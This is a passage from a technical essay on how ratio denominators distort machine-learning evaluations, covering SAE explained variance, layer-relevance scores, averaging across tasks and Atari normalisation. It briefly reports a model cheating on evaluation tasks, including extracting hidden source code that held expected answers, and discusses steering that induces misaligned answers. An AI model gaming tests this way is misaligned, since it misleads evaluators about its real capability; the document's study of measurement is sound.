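Explained variance measures the reconstruction directly, without running the rest of the model:

explained variance = 1 − average squared error / variance of the activations

The squared error is the squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction. The variance is the average squared distance between an activation and the mean activation. An SAE that always outputs the mean therefore scores 0%.

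Some researchers forget to subtract the mean when they calculate the denominator. They then divide the average squared error by the average squared length of the activations, which equals the variance plus the squared length of the mean. If the average squared error is 10, the variance is 25 and the squared length of the mean is 75, they get a normalised error of 10/100 = 0.1 instead of 10/25 = 0.4.

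| Denominator | Calculation | Score | Score for always outputting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred (variance only) | 1 − 10/25 | 60% | 0% |
| Uncentred (variance plus squared mean) | 1 − 10/100 | 90% | 75% |

The reconstruction is equally good in both rows. The uncentred score is higher because the mean makes up three quarters of the denominator, and reproducing the mean is easy. The ranking of SAEs on the same activations stays the same, as it does with loss recovered, but scores with different denominators aren't comparable.

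Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the squared error by the error from always predicting the mean. Their normalised error is the share of variance left unexplained, which would be 0.4 in this example. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a blog post about SAE evaluation, also says it uses mean-centred totals, so readers know which of the two scores to expect.

### The k-means comparison

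In early 2025, two problems with the denominator came up in a discussion about whether SAEs were better than simple clustering. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, wanted to know whether an SAE's high explained variance was evidence that activations are sums of a few features. An SAE could also score well if the activations just fell into clusters.

Heimersheim used k-means, a standard method that divides data into a chosen number of clusters and represents each point by the centre of its cluster. This resembles an SAE that can have only one active feature at a time. The test used either 4,096 or 16,384 clusters on activations from layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, a small model with 512 numbers in each activation.

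Heimersheim first reported, incorrectly, that k-means clustering explained up to 90% of the variance with one active feature, and that only SAEs with more than 100 active features matched it.

Josh Engels tried to replicate the result on Pythia and got only 60%. Engels noticed that Heimersheim's code didn't subtract the mean from the activations when calculating the denominator. With Heimersheim's formula, Engels got 72%, still lower than Heimersheim's scores. Heimersheim confirmed the mistake and published the scores from both calculations.

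| Layer | Clusters | Without subtracting the mean | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,096 | 88.9% | 85.7% |
| 3 | 16,384 | 90.2% | 87.4% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 80.4% | 72.0% |
| 4 | 16,384 | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The unexplained share grew by a factor of 1.29 in both rows for layer 3 and 1.43 in both rows for layer 4. The two rows for each layer should match if only the denominator changed, because the denominator depends on the layer and not on the number of clusters. The mean accounted for about 22% of the uncentred denominator at layer 3 and 30% at layer 4. Engels's unexplained share also differed by a factor of 1.43 between the two formulas (0.40/0.28), so failing to subtract the mean can explain the gap between 60% and 72%. Engels's score was still lower than Heimersheim's with the same formula, and that difference must have another cause.

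Subtracting the mean reduced the range for k-means from 80–90% to 72–87%. Heimersheim later described omitting this step as the minor error. The major one was calculating the k-means scores with one definition of unexplained variance and comparing them with SAE scores from a website that used another.

The usual definition is a ratio of means. It divides the average squared error over all activations by their average squared distance from the mean. The SAE scores came from SAEBench, which used a mean of ratios. It divided each activation's squared error by that activation's squared distance from the mean, then averaged the results.

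An invented example with two activations shows how far apart the two can be.

| | Squared distance from mean | Squared error | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation near the mean | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Activation far from the mean | 98 | 9.8 | 10% |
| Ratio of means | 50 | 5.4 | 10.8% |
| Mean of ratios | – | – | 30% |

The explained variance is 89% with the ratio of means and 70% with the mean of ratios. The mean of ratios gives both activations equal weight, although one is much closer to the mean and so has a much smaller denominator. A commenter pointed out that these denominators can be zero or nearly zero, and suspected that the formula was a bug. Heimersheim had understood it as an alternative definition, but considered it less principled because it didn't correspond to any obvious quantity.

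Heimersheim compared the two definitions on a range of SAEs and found that their unexplained shares were roughly proportional, though the factor differed between layers 3 and 4. Either definition could therefore rank SAEs at the same layer reasonably well. The mistake was to use one definition for k-means and the other for the SAEs. A third definition calculates the unexplained share separately for each dimension of an activation and then averages the results, so "explained variance" alone doesn't fully identify the calculation.

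After using the same definition for both methods, Heimersheim concluded that k-means did about as well as ordinary SAEs but worse than the better ones, and no longer considered the result evidence for or against SAEs. The better SAEs often explained more than 90% of the variance. Engels also tried GPT-2, where 3,072 clusters explained about 87% of the variance and an SAE with 32 active features explained about 95%. The SAE left about 5% of the variance unexplained, compared with about 13% for k-means, a larger relative difference than the eight-point gap in scores suggests.

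### What explained variance leaves out

Even with the right denominator, a high explained variance doesn't prove that an SAE has found the features a model uses. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct every activation perfectly with only one feature active at a time. It would need enough features to cover the space, just as k-means would need enough clusters. Such an SAE wouldn't show how the activations are organised.

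In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. Researchers can't calculate the share of features recovered from a real language model, because nobody has a complete list of its true features. But the result shows that explained variance is not a safe substitute for that measure.

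The unexplained part can still be informative. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides it into features the SAE missed, errors that are a linear function of the activation, and nonlinear errors. The nonlinear errors increased the model's loss in proportion to their size, so a larger reconstruction error tends to mean more damage. Gao and colleagues found a similarly regular relation between squared error and damage when they varied an SAE's size but kept the number of active features fixed.

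However, the relation between squared error and loss differs across kinds of SAE. Gao and colleagues' preferred design, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features, improved loss more than it improved squared error. At the same squared error, it raised the language model's loss less than the alternatives did. An evaluator who compared the designs only by explained variance would have underestimated its advantage.

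### Retained accuracy in compressed models

Large denominators can also hide damage in ordinary benchmarks. Developers compress models by removing some of their weights or storing them less precisely, and may report what fraction of the original accuracy remains. If the original accuracy includes points that a model could get by guessing, those points count as accuracy that the compressed model kept.

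Suppose a model answers 45% of four-option questions correctly before compression and 40% afterwards. It has retained 40/45, or 89%, of its accuracy. But random guessing would score 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing has fallen from 20 percentage points to 15, which is only 75% of what it was.

| Accuracy before and after | Options | Raw accuracy retained | Accuracy above chance retained |
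|---|---|---|---|
| 45% to 40% | 4 | 89% | 75% |
| 90% to 80% | 4 | 89% | 85% |
| 55% to 52% | 2 | 95% | 40% |
| 45% to 25% | 4 | 56% | 0% |

The first two models retain the same share of their raw accuracy, but the first has lost a larger part of its advantage over guessing. The third retains 95% of its raw accuracy but has lost more than half of its advantage. The last model does no better than guessing and still retains 56% of its raw accuracy.

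Correcting for chance makes the loss easier to see but the ratio noisier. With 1,000 questions and independent errors, the first model's retained share has a standard error of about 5 points for raw accuracy and 10 points for accuracy above chance. The evidence that compression did harm is about equally strong either way, because both ratios reflect the same five-point drop. If the original model was barely better than chance, the denominator is too small for the corrected ratio to be useful.

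## False peaks across layers, steering strengths and filtered samples

When a ratio's denominator changes between layers or settings, the ratio can peak where the measurement does not. A rate can also show a false peak when the number of cases that pass a filter changes.

### A peak that comes from the reference

A ratio N/D rises whenever D falls by a larger percentage than N, because the slope of ln(N/D) is the slope of ln N minus the slope of ln D. For example, if N falls by 10% and D by 20%, the ratio rises by 12.5%.

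In the invented example below, a researcher alters a model's activations at each of six layers and measures the effect on the output. The reference is the effect of a random alteration of the same size.

| Layer | Effect | Reference effect | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1.7 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 2.0 | 0.18 |
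| 5 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10.0 | 0.09 |

The ratio peaks at 10 in layer 6, which has the smallest effect of the six layers. Between layers 5 and 6, the effect falls by a factor of 2.8 and the reference by a factor of 14, so the ratio rises by a factor of 14/2.8 = 5.

The ratio also hides the real peak. The alteration's effect and the difference are both highest in layer 4, but the ratio stays at 2 from layer 3 to layer 5 because the effect and the reference both rise by 20% and then fall by 22%.

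If the researcher has measured the reference precisely, the ratio of 10 is correct, and the chosen alteration has ten times the effect of a random one at layer 6. This shows that the alteration is selective there, but not that layer 6 is the most important layer for the output. If the reference has a standard error of 0.01, as large as the reference itself, even the selectivity is doubtful. Picking the layer with the highest ratio favours layers where the reference is small and imprecisely measured.

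### Residual streams that grow with depth

In practice, denominators often change with depth. A common one is the norm of the residual stream, the length of its activation vector. Researchers found in 2023 that this norm grows roughly exponentially across layers in a range of language models. In GPT-2 XL it grew by about 4.5% per layer, which compounds to a factor of about eight over the model's 48 layers.

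Each layer adds a vector, called an update, to the stream. As the stream grows, an update of the same length becomes a smaller fraction of it. If the stream has length 100, an update of length 5 is 5% of it. After 30 layers of 5% growth, the stream has length 432, and the same update is only 1.2% of it.

The residual stream's length would grow with depth even if every layer wrote an equally large update. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives this growth for L layers that add independent random vectors of length 1. The dot products between different vectors average zero, so the expected squared length of the sum is L, and the stream's length is about √L. After 16 layers, another update of length 1 is about a quarter of the stream's length, and after 64 layers it is about an eighth. A later layer would need an output of length about √L to be able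 to overwrite the stream.

Exponential growth requires the updates to get longer too. If each update is perpendicular to the stream and 30% as long, the stream's length is multiplied by √(1 + 0.3²), or 1.044, at every layer. A plot of relative update size would be a flat line at 30%, even though the updates became about eight times as long over 48 layers. Layers 3 to 5 of the invented example show the same pattern.

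The researchers who reported the growth in 2023 offered a tentative explanation. Most current models use layer normalisation, which rescales the stream to a standard length before each attention or MLP block reads it. It may be hard for a block to erase old information from the stream exactly, but the block can easily outweigh it by writing new information on a slightly larger scale.

The growth can be uneven. *PDTrim* (2025), a paper on removing parts of models, lists norms for Qwen2.5-7B that go from 14 at layer 0 to 25 at layer 2, jump to 116 at layer 3, and reach 620 at layer 27. An update of length 10 would be 40% of a norm of 25 but under 9% of a norm of 116. A plot of relative update size could therefore drop sharply between neighbouring layers whose updates were the same size.

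*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream drops sharply near the middle of the model and stays low until the last few layers. The ratio alone doesn't show whether the later layers add less or the stream has grown.

There is still a good argument for using the ratio here. Layer normalisation makes the next block respond to the direction of the stream and not its length, so a small relative update barely changes what that block receives. Researchers treat this as a weakness of deep models. *DepthBench* (2026) calls it both the "Curse of Depth" and "Pre-LN dilution", and *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) proposes a design in which a layer's influence no longer depends on the norm.

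The norm-agnostic design also removes the part of each update that is parallel to the stream, because that part lengthens the stream without turning it. Relative size doesn't account for direction, so an update of 10% counts the same whether it is perpendicular and turns the stream by about 6 degrees, or parallel and doesn't turn it at all.

### Cosine similarity and the damage from removing a layer

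Cosine similarity measures only the turn. For a layer with input x and output y, it is

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the two norms. It is 1 if the layer leaves the direction of the stream unchanged. Researchers often score a layer's relevance as 1 minus the similarity, and remove the lowest-scoring layers to make the model smaller.

The score shrinks quickly as the stream grows. If an update is perpendicular to the stream and has relative size ρ, the similarity is 1/√(1 + ρ²), so the score is roughly ρ²/2 when ρ is small. An update of length 10 scores 0.072 when the stream's norm is 25 and 0.00013 when it is 620. The layer would look about 550 times as relevant in the smaller stream, although its update is the same length in both.

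Similarity can also be high when a layer's update is fairly large. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) classifies some layers as "idle" because their similarity exceeds 95%, but a perpendicular update can be almost a third as long as the stream and still leave a similarity of 95%. If perpendicular updates alone made a model's stream grow by 4.5% per layer, every layer would have a similarity of 1/1.045, or 95.7%, and would count as idle.

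In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) compared the score with the damage from removing a layer. They removed each of the 28 middle layers of Pythia, Mistral and OLMo in turn and measured the change in accuracy on ten datasets. Removing layers with higher scores tended to cause more damage, but the absolute correlation was only 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. A straight-line fit to the scores would therefore explain 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation in damage.

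Hinostroza and colleagues also ranked the layers by score and by damage, and the two ranks differed in 93.8% of cases. This measure is strict, because even an error of one place counts as a miss. But a random ordering of 28 layers would miss in 96.4% of cases (27 out of 28), so the score was barely better than chance at giving the exact rank. The ranks differed by an amount the researchers considered substantial in 53.6% of cases.

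The score fails most clearly on layer 16 of OLMo, which scores low even though removing it reduced accuracy by 66% on average and brought the model down to chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Hinostroza and colleagues attribute this to a snowball effect, in which a layer makes a small change that later layers amplify. They also prove that for any score above zero, however small, and any dataset without duplicate inputs, there is a transformer with perfect accuracy whose lowest-scoring layer has exactly that score and whose accuracy falls to zero without that layer. Their construction combines a snowball effect with other layers that score high but contribute nothing, because their large changes are in dimensions that don't affect the output.

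*Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) supports the empirical finding. Across three models, the correlation between how similar layers' representations were and how much damage removing them did was +0.18, +0.01 and −0.07. It should have been clearly negative if layers with similar representations did redundant work. A measure of how much one layer's computation depends on another's predicted the damage better, with correlations of 0.57, 0.49 and 0.32.

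Some evidence supports normalising. *PDTrim* compared similarity measures by removing 15% of the parameters of two models, and cosine similarity gave better results than the dot product or the distance between vectors, both of which depend on the norm. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) found a correlation of 0.55 between the normalised change in a Qwen model's activations and the accuracy lost when it disabled the component responsible. Dividing by the norm may well be better than ignoring the drift, but the resulting proxy can still be badly wrong about a particular layer.

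Hinostroza and colleagues propose scoring a layer by the share of above-chance accuracy the model loses when that layer is removed. They found that a layer's importance depended on the task. Removing block 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on a mathematics dataset and about 1% on a coding dataset, a difference the cosine plots had not shown. When they used the score to choose which layers of LLaMA-3-8B to remove, the model kept over 75% accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, after losing 22% of its layers. An earlier study had removed layers by cosine similarity and concluded that reasoning tasks need nearly all of them.

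Hinostroza and colleagues warn against using the score for models below chance, but the same caution applies to models just above chance. If the full model scores 0.27 on four-option questions, where chance is 0.25, a drop of one percentage point gives a layer a relevance of 0.5.

### When the raw measurement has the false dip

Sometimes the raw plot misleads and the ratio corrects it. An example comes from *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (Du and Ma, 2026), which studies language models that generate text as continuous vectors and convert the vectors to tokens at the end. The decoder, which does the conversion, scores each possible token. The margin is the top token's score minus the runner-up's.

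A token with a small margin looks fragile. But how easily it flips to another token also depends on the decoder's sensitivity, meaning how fast the margin shrinks as the vectors change. To a first approximation,

smallest change that flips the token ≈ margin / sensitivity

Suppose the margin is 6 early in generation, 2 in the middle and 8 at the end, while the sensitivity is 3, 1 and 4. The raw margin falls to a third of its early value in the middle, which suggests that tokens are unstable there. But the ratio of margin to sensitivity is 2 throughout, so a disturbance of the same size would flip the token at every stage. This argument for dividing by sensitivity is standard in research on classifier robustness.

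Du and Ma checked scores of this type against tokens that flipped. Some flipped under disturbances smaller than the estimated limit, so Du and Ma treat the score as a diagnostic, not a guarantee. One difficulty is that a token's stability depends on its neighbours. When Du and Ma held some vectors fixed and disturbed only those around them, the decoder changed between 1.1% and 2.4% of its decisions on the fixed ones. A sensitivity calculated from a token's own vector alone would not include this effect.

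Whether to plot raw or normalised values depends on what the researcher wants to predict. The size of the disturbance that flips a token is approximately the margin divided by the sensitivity, so the ratio is the natural quantity to plot. No such derivation links a layer's cosine similarity to the accuracy lost by removing it, and the measured link is weak. In the six-layer example, a researcher who wants to change the output as much as possible should use the effect and choose layer 4. One who wants the most selective intervention should use the ratio, after checking that the reference at layer 6 is not mostly noise.

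Where there is no derivation, the researcher can decide between the raw measurement and the ratio by removing, disturbing or otherwise intervening on a few layers and seeing which better predicts the effect.

### Misalignment among the answers that remain coherent

The denominator of a conditional rate can become very small if fewer cases pass the filter as a setting changes. This is a particular problem in activation steering, where researchers add a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. At high steering strengths the model starts to produce nonsense, so evaluators of misalignment often have a judge model rate each answer for coherence and then drop the incoherent ones. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), for example, drops answers that score 50 or less out of 100 before counting how many of the rest are misaligned. One variant keeps only answers that score above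 99.

Nadaf added a vector associated with a reckless persona to a model with no harmful fine-tuning and collected 700 answers at each steering strength. The published results are detailed enough to track the denominator across the sweep.

| Dose | Coherent answers | Misaligned, share of all answers | Misaligned, share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 700 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.30 | 687 | 45% | about 46% |
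| 0.50 | 33 | 5% | 87% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0% | undefined |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0.3% | 100% |

Between doses of 0.30 and 0.50, the share among coherent answers nearly doubles while the share among all answers falls by almost nine tenths. At a dose of 1.00, the only coherent answer was misaligned, which makes 100%. (I calculated the figures in the last column from Nadaf's results, except for the 87%. Nadaf gives each question equal weight in the misaligned shares, whatever the number of answers, so they can't be converted exactly into counts.)

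The 87% is imprecise because it is based on only 33 answers, but a larger sample wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the coherent answers may come from different questions at each dose. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 40 of 100 questions at a low dose, and all 100 answers are coherent. At a higher dose, 35 of the 40 harmful answers and five of the 60 harmless ones remain coherent. No answer has changed from harmless to harmful, but the rate rises from 40% to 88% (35 of 40) because the model has become incoherent on most of the questions it used to answer safely.

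Nadaf avoids drawing conclusions from this part of the sweep. The paper calculates the slope of misalignment against dose using only doses up to 0.30, a limit set before the experiment, and warns against comparing rates above that limit with rates below it.

Keeping every answer in the denominator has a different drawback. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B on 313 harmful requests and counted the answers that were both harmful and coherent.

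| Strength | Coherent answers | Harmful and coherent | Share of all 313 | Share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 63 | 40 | 12.8% | 63% |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The share of all requests that got harmful answers peaked at 37% at a steering strength of 2.5 and then fell to zero. At a strength of 5, the model mostly produced repeated markers or nearly empty text, so Cao and colleagues rule out the idea that very strong steering makes it safe again. None of the coherent answers were harmful, but there were only four. A model that gave harmful answers half the time would produce none in four attempts about 6% of the time.

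Evaluators should report the number of coherent answers beside either rate, since this resolves most of the confusion. They can also limit how far that number falls. For each steering direction it tests closely, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers are incoherent. Under that limit, the rate among coherent answers can be at most 1/0.9, or 1.11, times the rate among all answers. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares steering methods at the same average coherence, by searching for strengths that bring each method close to the target and then interpolating between the nearest results. This is fairer than comparing methods at equal strength, though two methods with the same average coherence may still lose coherence on different questions.

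Another check is to compare only the items that pass the filter in both conditions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) did this for models before and after fine-tuning. The recalculated changes in behaviour had a correlation of 1.00 with the original ones across 752 combinations, so the filter had not distorted the comparison between them. However, the correlation would not reveal a shift that affected every combination equally, and the check can't show how a model would have behaved on the items that failed the filter.

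### Discarded runs in a time-horizon estimate

Discarding cases can change a headline result even when the evaluator has a good reason to discard them. In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) gives three estimates.

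| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

An invented example shows how discarding runs in which the model cheats can raise its estimated success rate. Suppose that in ten runs on long tasks, the model succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in two and cheats in five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluator discards those five runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success.

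Discarding the runs in which a model cheated does no harm if cheating is unrelated to whether the model could have solved the task. But if a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding those runs removes mostly failures and inflates its score. Counting them all as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, and the evaluator can't observe which ones.

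Discarding the cheating attempts also made the estimate much less precise. METR had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the interval is nearly 900 times the lower end, compared with eight times when cheating counts as failure. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

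### Correlation from a shared denominator

Dividing two unrelated series by the same changing quantity can make them appear related. Karl Pearson described this in 1897 and called it spurious correlation, and Kronmal returned to it in 1993.

A simulation small enough to check by hand shows the problem. It has two effects, A and B, and a reference, Z, each equal to 1 or 2, with one layer for every combination of values.

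| Layer | A | B | Z | A/Z | B/Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A and B have a correlation of exactly zero, because each value of A occurs equally often with each value of B. The ratios A/Z and B/Z have a correlation of 0.47, because the larger denominator in layers 5 to 8 halves them both. If Z is 1 or 10 instead of 1 or 2, the correlation rises to 0.78.

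Logarithms make the general rule simple. If A, B and Z are independent, and v stands for the variance of each one's logarithm, then

correlation of ln(A/Z) and ln(B/Z) = v_Z / √((v_A + v_Z)(v_B + v_Z))

The correlation is 0.5 when all three variances are equal and 0.9 when v_Z is nine times each of the other two. It is zero only if Z doesn't vary.

In interpretability, the shared denominator could be the norm of the residual stream. Suppose a researcher divides the lengths of each layer's attention and MLP outputs by this norm and finds that the two ratios fall together with depth. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the norm grows 44-fold between the first layer and the last, both ratios would tend to fall even if the two lengths varied at random. The correlation between the ratios correctly describes relative sizes, but it isn't evidence that attention and MLP blocks produce larger outputs in the same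 layers.

To estimate how much correlation the shared denominator produces by itself, the researcher can shuffle the attention lengths among the layers, shuffle the MLP lengths separately, divide both by the norms in their original order and recalculate the correlation, repeating the whole procedure many times. If the shuffled data typically give a correlation of 0.8, a correlation of 0.8 in the real data is what one would expect from two unrelated series.

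## Averaging ratios over tasks

Evaluators usually combine results from many tasks into one score. When they average ratios, the denominators affect how much each task counts, so two evaluators who choose different denominators can rank the same systems differently from the same measurements.

### Mean of ratios and ratio of means

Let N_i and D_i be the numerator and denominator on task i, R_i = N_i/D_i their ratio, and k the number of tasks. The mean of ratios is

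(1/k) × Σ N_i/D_i

Each raw result N_i therefore has a weight of 1/(kD_i), so halving a task's denominator doubles the weight of each raw point on that task.

The ratio of means adds up the numerators and the denominators before dividing. Since N_i = D_iR_i, it equals

ΣN_i / ΣD_i = Σ (D_i/ΣD) × R_i

Here each ratio is weighted by its task's share of the total denominator, so a raw point counts the same on every task. The invented example below has two tasks with gap-closed scores.

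| | Wide gap | Narrow gap |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained over the floor | 10 | 1.6 |
| Gap between floor and ceiling | 50 | 2 |
| Ratio | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Effect of one more point on the mean of ratios | +0.01 | +0.25 |
| Effect of one more point on the ratio of means | +0.019 | +0.019 |

The mean of ratios is 0.5, but the ratio of means is 11.6/52, or 0.22. In general,

ratio of means = mean of ratios + cov(R, D) / mean of D

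The mean of the ratios equals the ratio of the means if the ratios are uncorrelated with the denominators. In the example, the narrow gap has the higher ratio, so the covariance is negative and the ratio of the means is lower.

Either average can mislead. A noisy task with a small denominator can dominate the mean of ratios, while the ratio of means can hide a complete failure on such a task, just as pooled faithfulness can hide a failure on prompts with weak responses. The ratio of means also requires all tasks to use the same unit. An evaluator can add seconds from different tasks, but the sum of points from a basketball game and a detective game is meaningless.

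### Two systems that each look five times slower

Suppose system A takes 1 second on one task and 10 seconds on another, and system B takes 10 seconds and 1 second.

| | A | B | B's time / A's time | A's time / B's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 1 s | 10 s | 10 | 0.1 |
| Task 2 | 10 s | 1 s | 0.1 | 10 |
| Arithmetic mean | 5.5 s | 5.5 s | 5.05 | 5.05 |
| Geometric mean | 3.16 s | 3.16 s | 1 | 1 |

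Both systems need 11 seconds in total. But B appears to take about five times as long as A on average when A is the reference, and A appears to take about five times as long as B when B is the reference. This happens because the arithmetic mean gives a slowdown more weight than an equivalent speedup. Taking ten times as long raises a ratio of 1 by 9, while taking a tenth of the time lowers it by only 0.9. Whenever the ratios differ between tasks, the two arithmetic means multiply to more than 1, so they can't both be correct estimates of the systems' relative speed.

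An evaluator who reports speed-ups instead of relative times gets the opposite result from the same data. B's speed-ups over A are 0.1 and 10, which also average 5.05, so B now looks five times faster.

Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that evaluators should summarise normalised results with the geometric mean, the kth root of the product of k values. It has the property

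geometric mean of (x/y) = geometric mean of x / geometric mean of y

Changing the reference therefore divides every system's average by the same number and leaves the comparison between systems unchanged. In the example, A and B have equal averages with either reference.

### What the geometric mean does to total time

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, objected that this result is consistent but "consistently wrong". Smith took the faster computer to be the one that finishes the same set of programs in less time. The main example compares three computers on two programs, each with 100 million arithmetic operations.

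| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 s | 10 s | 20 s |
| Program 2 | 1,000 s | 100 s | 20 s |
| Total time | 1,001 s | 110 s | 40 s |
| Arithmetic mean speed | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean speed | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean speed | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

The speeds are in millions of operations per second. By the arithmetic mean, Computer 1 is the fastest by a factor of nine, although it takes 25 times as long as Computer 3 to run both programs. By the geometric mean, Computers 1 and 2 are equally fast, although Computer 2 takes a ninth as long to run the pair.

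No single mix of the two programs reproduces the geometric mean's results for all three computers. The geometric mean rates Computers 1 and 2 as equal. A textbook supplement, *Choosing the Right Mean*, shows that their total times match only if Program 1 runs 100 times as often as Program 2, when each computer needs 1,100 seconds. On that mix Computer 3 needs 2,020 seconds, so it is the slowest of the three, although the geometric mean ranks it fastest.

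Smith also used an example from Fleming and Wallace's article as evidence against their argument. The workload consists of two programs, weighted 60% and 40%. Processor Y takes 10 units of time on the first and 80 on the second, for a weighted average of 38. This makes it the slowest of three processors, although it is the fastest by the weighted geometric mean.

For speeds, Smith instead proposes the harmonic mean, which is the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals. If every program does the same amount of work, this equals the total work divided by the total time, so it ranks the three computers by how soon they finish. The arithmetic mean of their times also ranks them this way.

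However, the harmonic mean doesn't fix ratios that have already been normalised task by task. In the earlier example, B's speed-ups over A have a harmonic mean of 2/(10 + 0.1), or about 0.2, and so do A's speed-ups over B. Each system again looks five times slower than the other. The harmonic mean of speed-ups matches total time only if the reference system spends equal time on every task. Smith advised adding up the times first and then dividing by the reference, which makes the final score a ratio of means.

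### When each mean fits

The dispute has continued for forty years, partly because the two sides want to measure different things. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, argues that Smith's case depends on an unstated assumption that the programs run one after another. That assumption holds for the parts of one long program, where a second saved anywhere is worth the same, but not for most benchmark suites. On one machine, the perlbench test takes 503 seconds and the x264 test takes 113, but that doesn't make perlbench 4.5 times as important.

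Nematallah recommends the geometric mean when the same percentage improvement should count equally on every task, and the harmonic mean of speeds when the same time saving should count equally. The arithmetic mean fits quantities that add up directly, such as energy used.

The choice of mean matters most when one result is extreme. If a program makes one of two tasks ten times as fast and leaves the other unchanged, its average speed-up is 5.5 by the arithmetic mean, 3.2 by the geometric mean and 1.8 by the harmonic mean. The choice can also change how real machines rank. Among more than 9,000 published results, Nematallah found a Supermicro computer with a slightly higher arithmetic mean than an NEC one, although the NEC's harmonic mean was 19% higher.

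Nematallah's rule suits AI benchmarks fairly well, because the length of a test task usually depends on arbitrary choices by whoever built it. But the geometric mean requires positive numbers, and a gap-closed score is zero at the floor and negative below it. This is one reason researchers have mostly used other averages for Atari game scores, the best-known gap-closed scores in AI.

### Human-normalised Atari scores

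Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, have long tested their algorithms on dozens of Atari 2600 video games. The human-normalised score is

(agent − random play) / (human − random play)

The table uses reference scores that are common in Atari research.

| Game | Random play | Human player | Gap | Value of one extra point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Dunk | −18.6 | −16.4 | 2.2 | 0.45 |
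| James Bond | 29.0 | 302.8 | 273.8 | 0.0037 |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 69,546.4 | 0.000014 |

A point on Double Dunk adds about 31,600 times as much to the mean normalised score as a point on Private Eye. Much of this difference is intended, since Double Dunk is a basketball game scored in ones, twos and threes, and Private Eye awards points by the thousand. A ratio of means would be no better, because Double Dunk would have 0.003% of the weight in an average of these two games.

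In Double Dunk, the human player was hardly better than random play. The score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and the human lost by 16.4 while random play lost by 18.6. An agent that draws therefore gets a normalised score of 18.6/2.2, or 8.5 times the human level. This ratio reflects the weakness of the human result at least as much as the strength of the agent.

A few such games can dominate the mean. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports that two algorithms, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, had human-normalised scores above 50 on James Bond. Over the paper's 55 games, an algorithm that scored 50 on James Bond and played every other game at random would average 0.91, which looks like nearly human performance. If it matched the human score on the other 54 games, it would average 1.89, and almost half of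 that would come from James Bond.

### Why the mean and the median both fail

Many researchers switched to the median for this reason. Agarwal and colleagues tested its reliability on Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an algorithm two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. Most published results used three or five training runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five algorithms 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs to see what a researcher with fewer runs might have reported.

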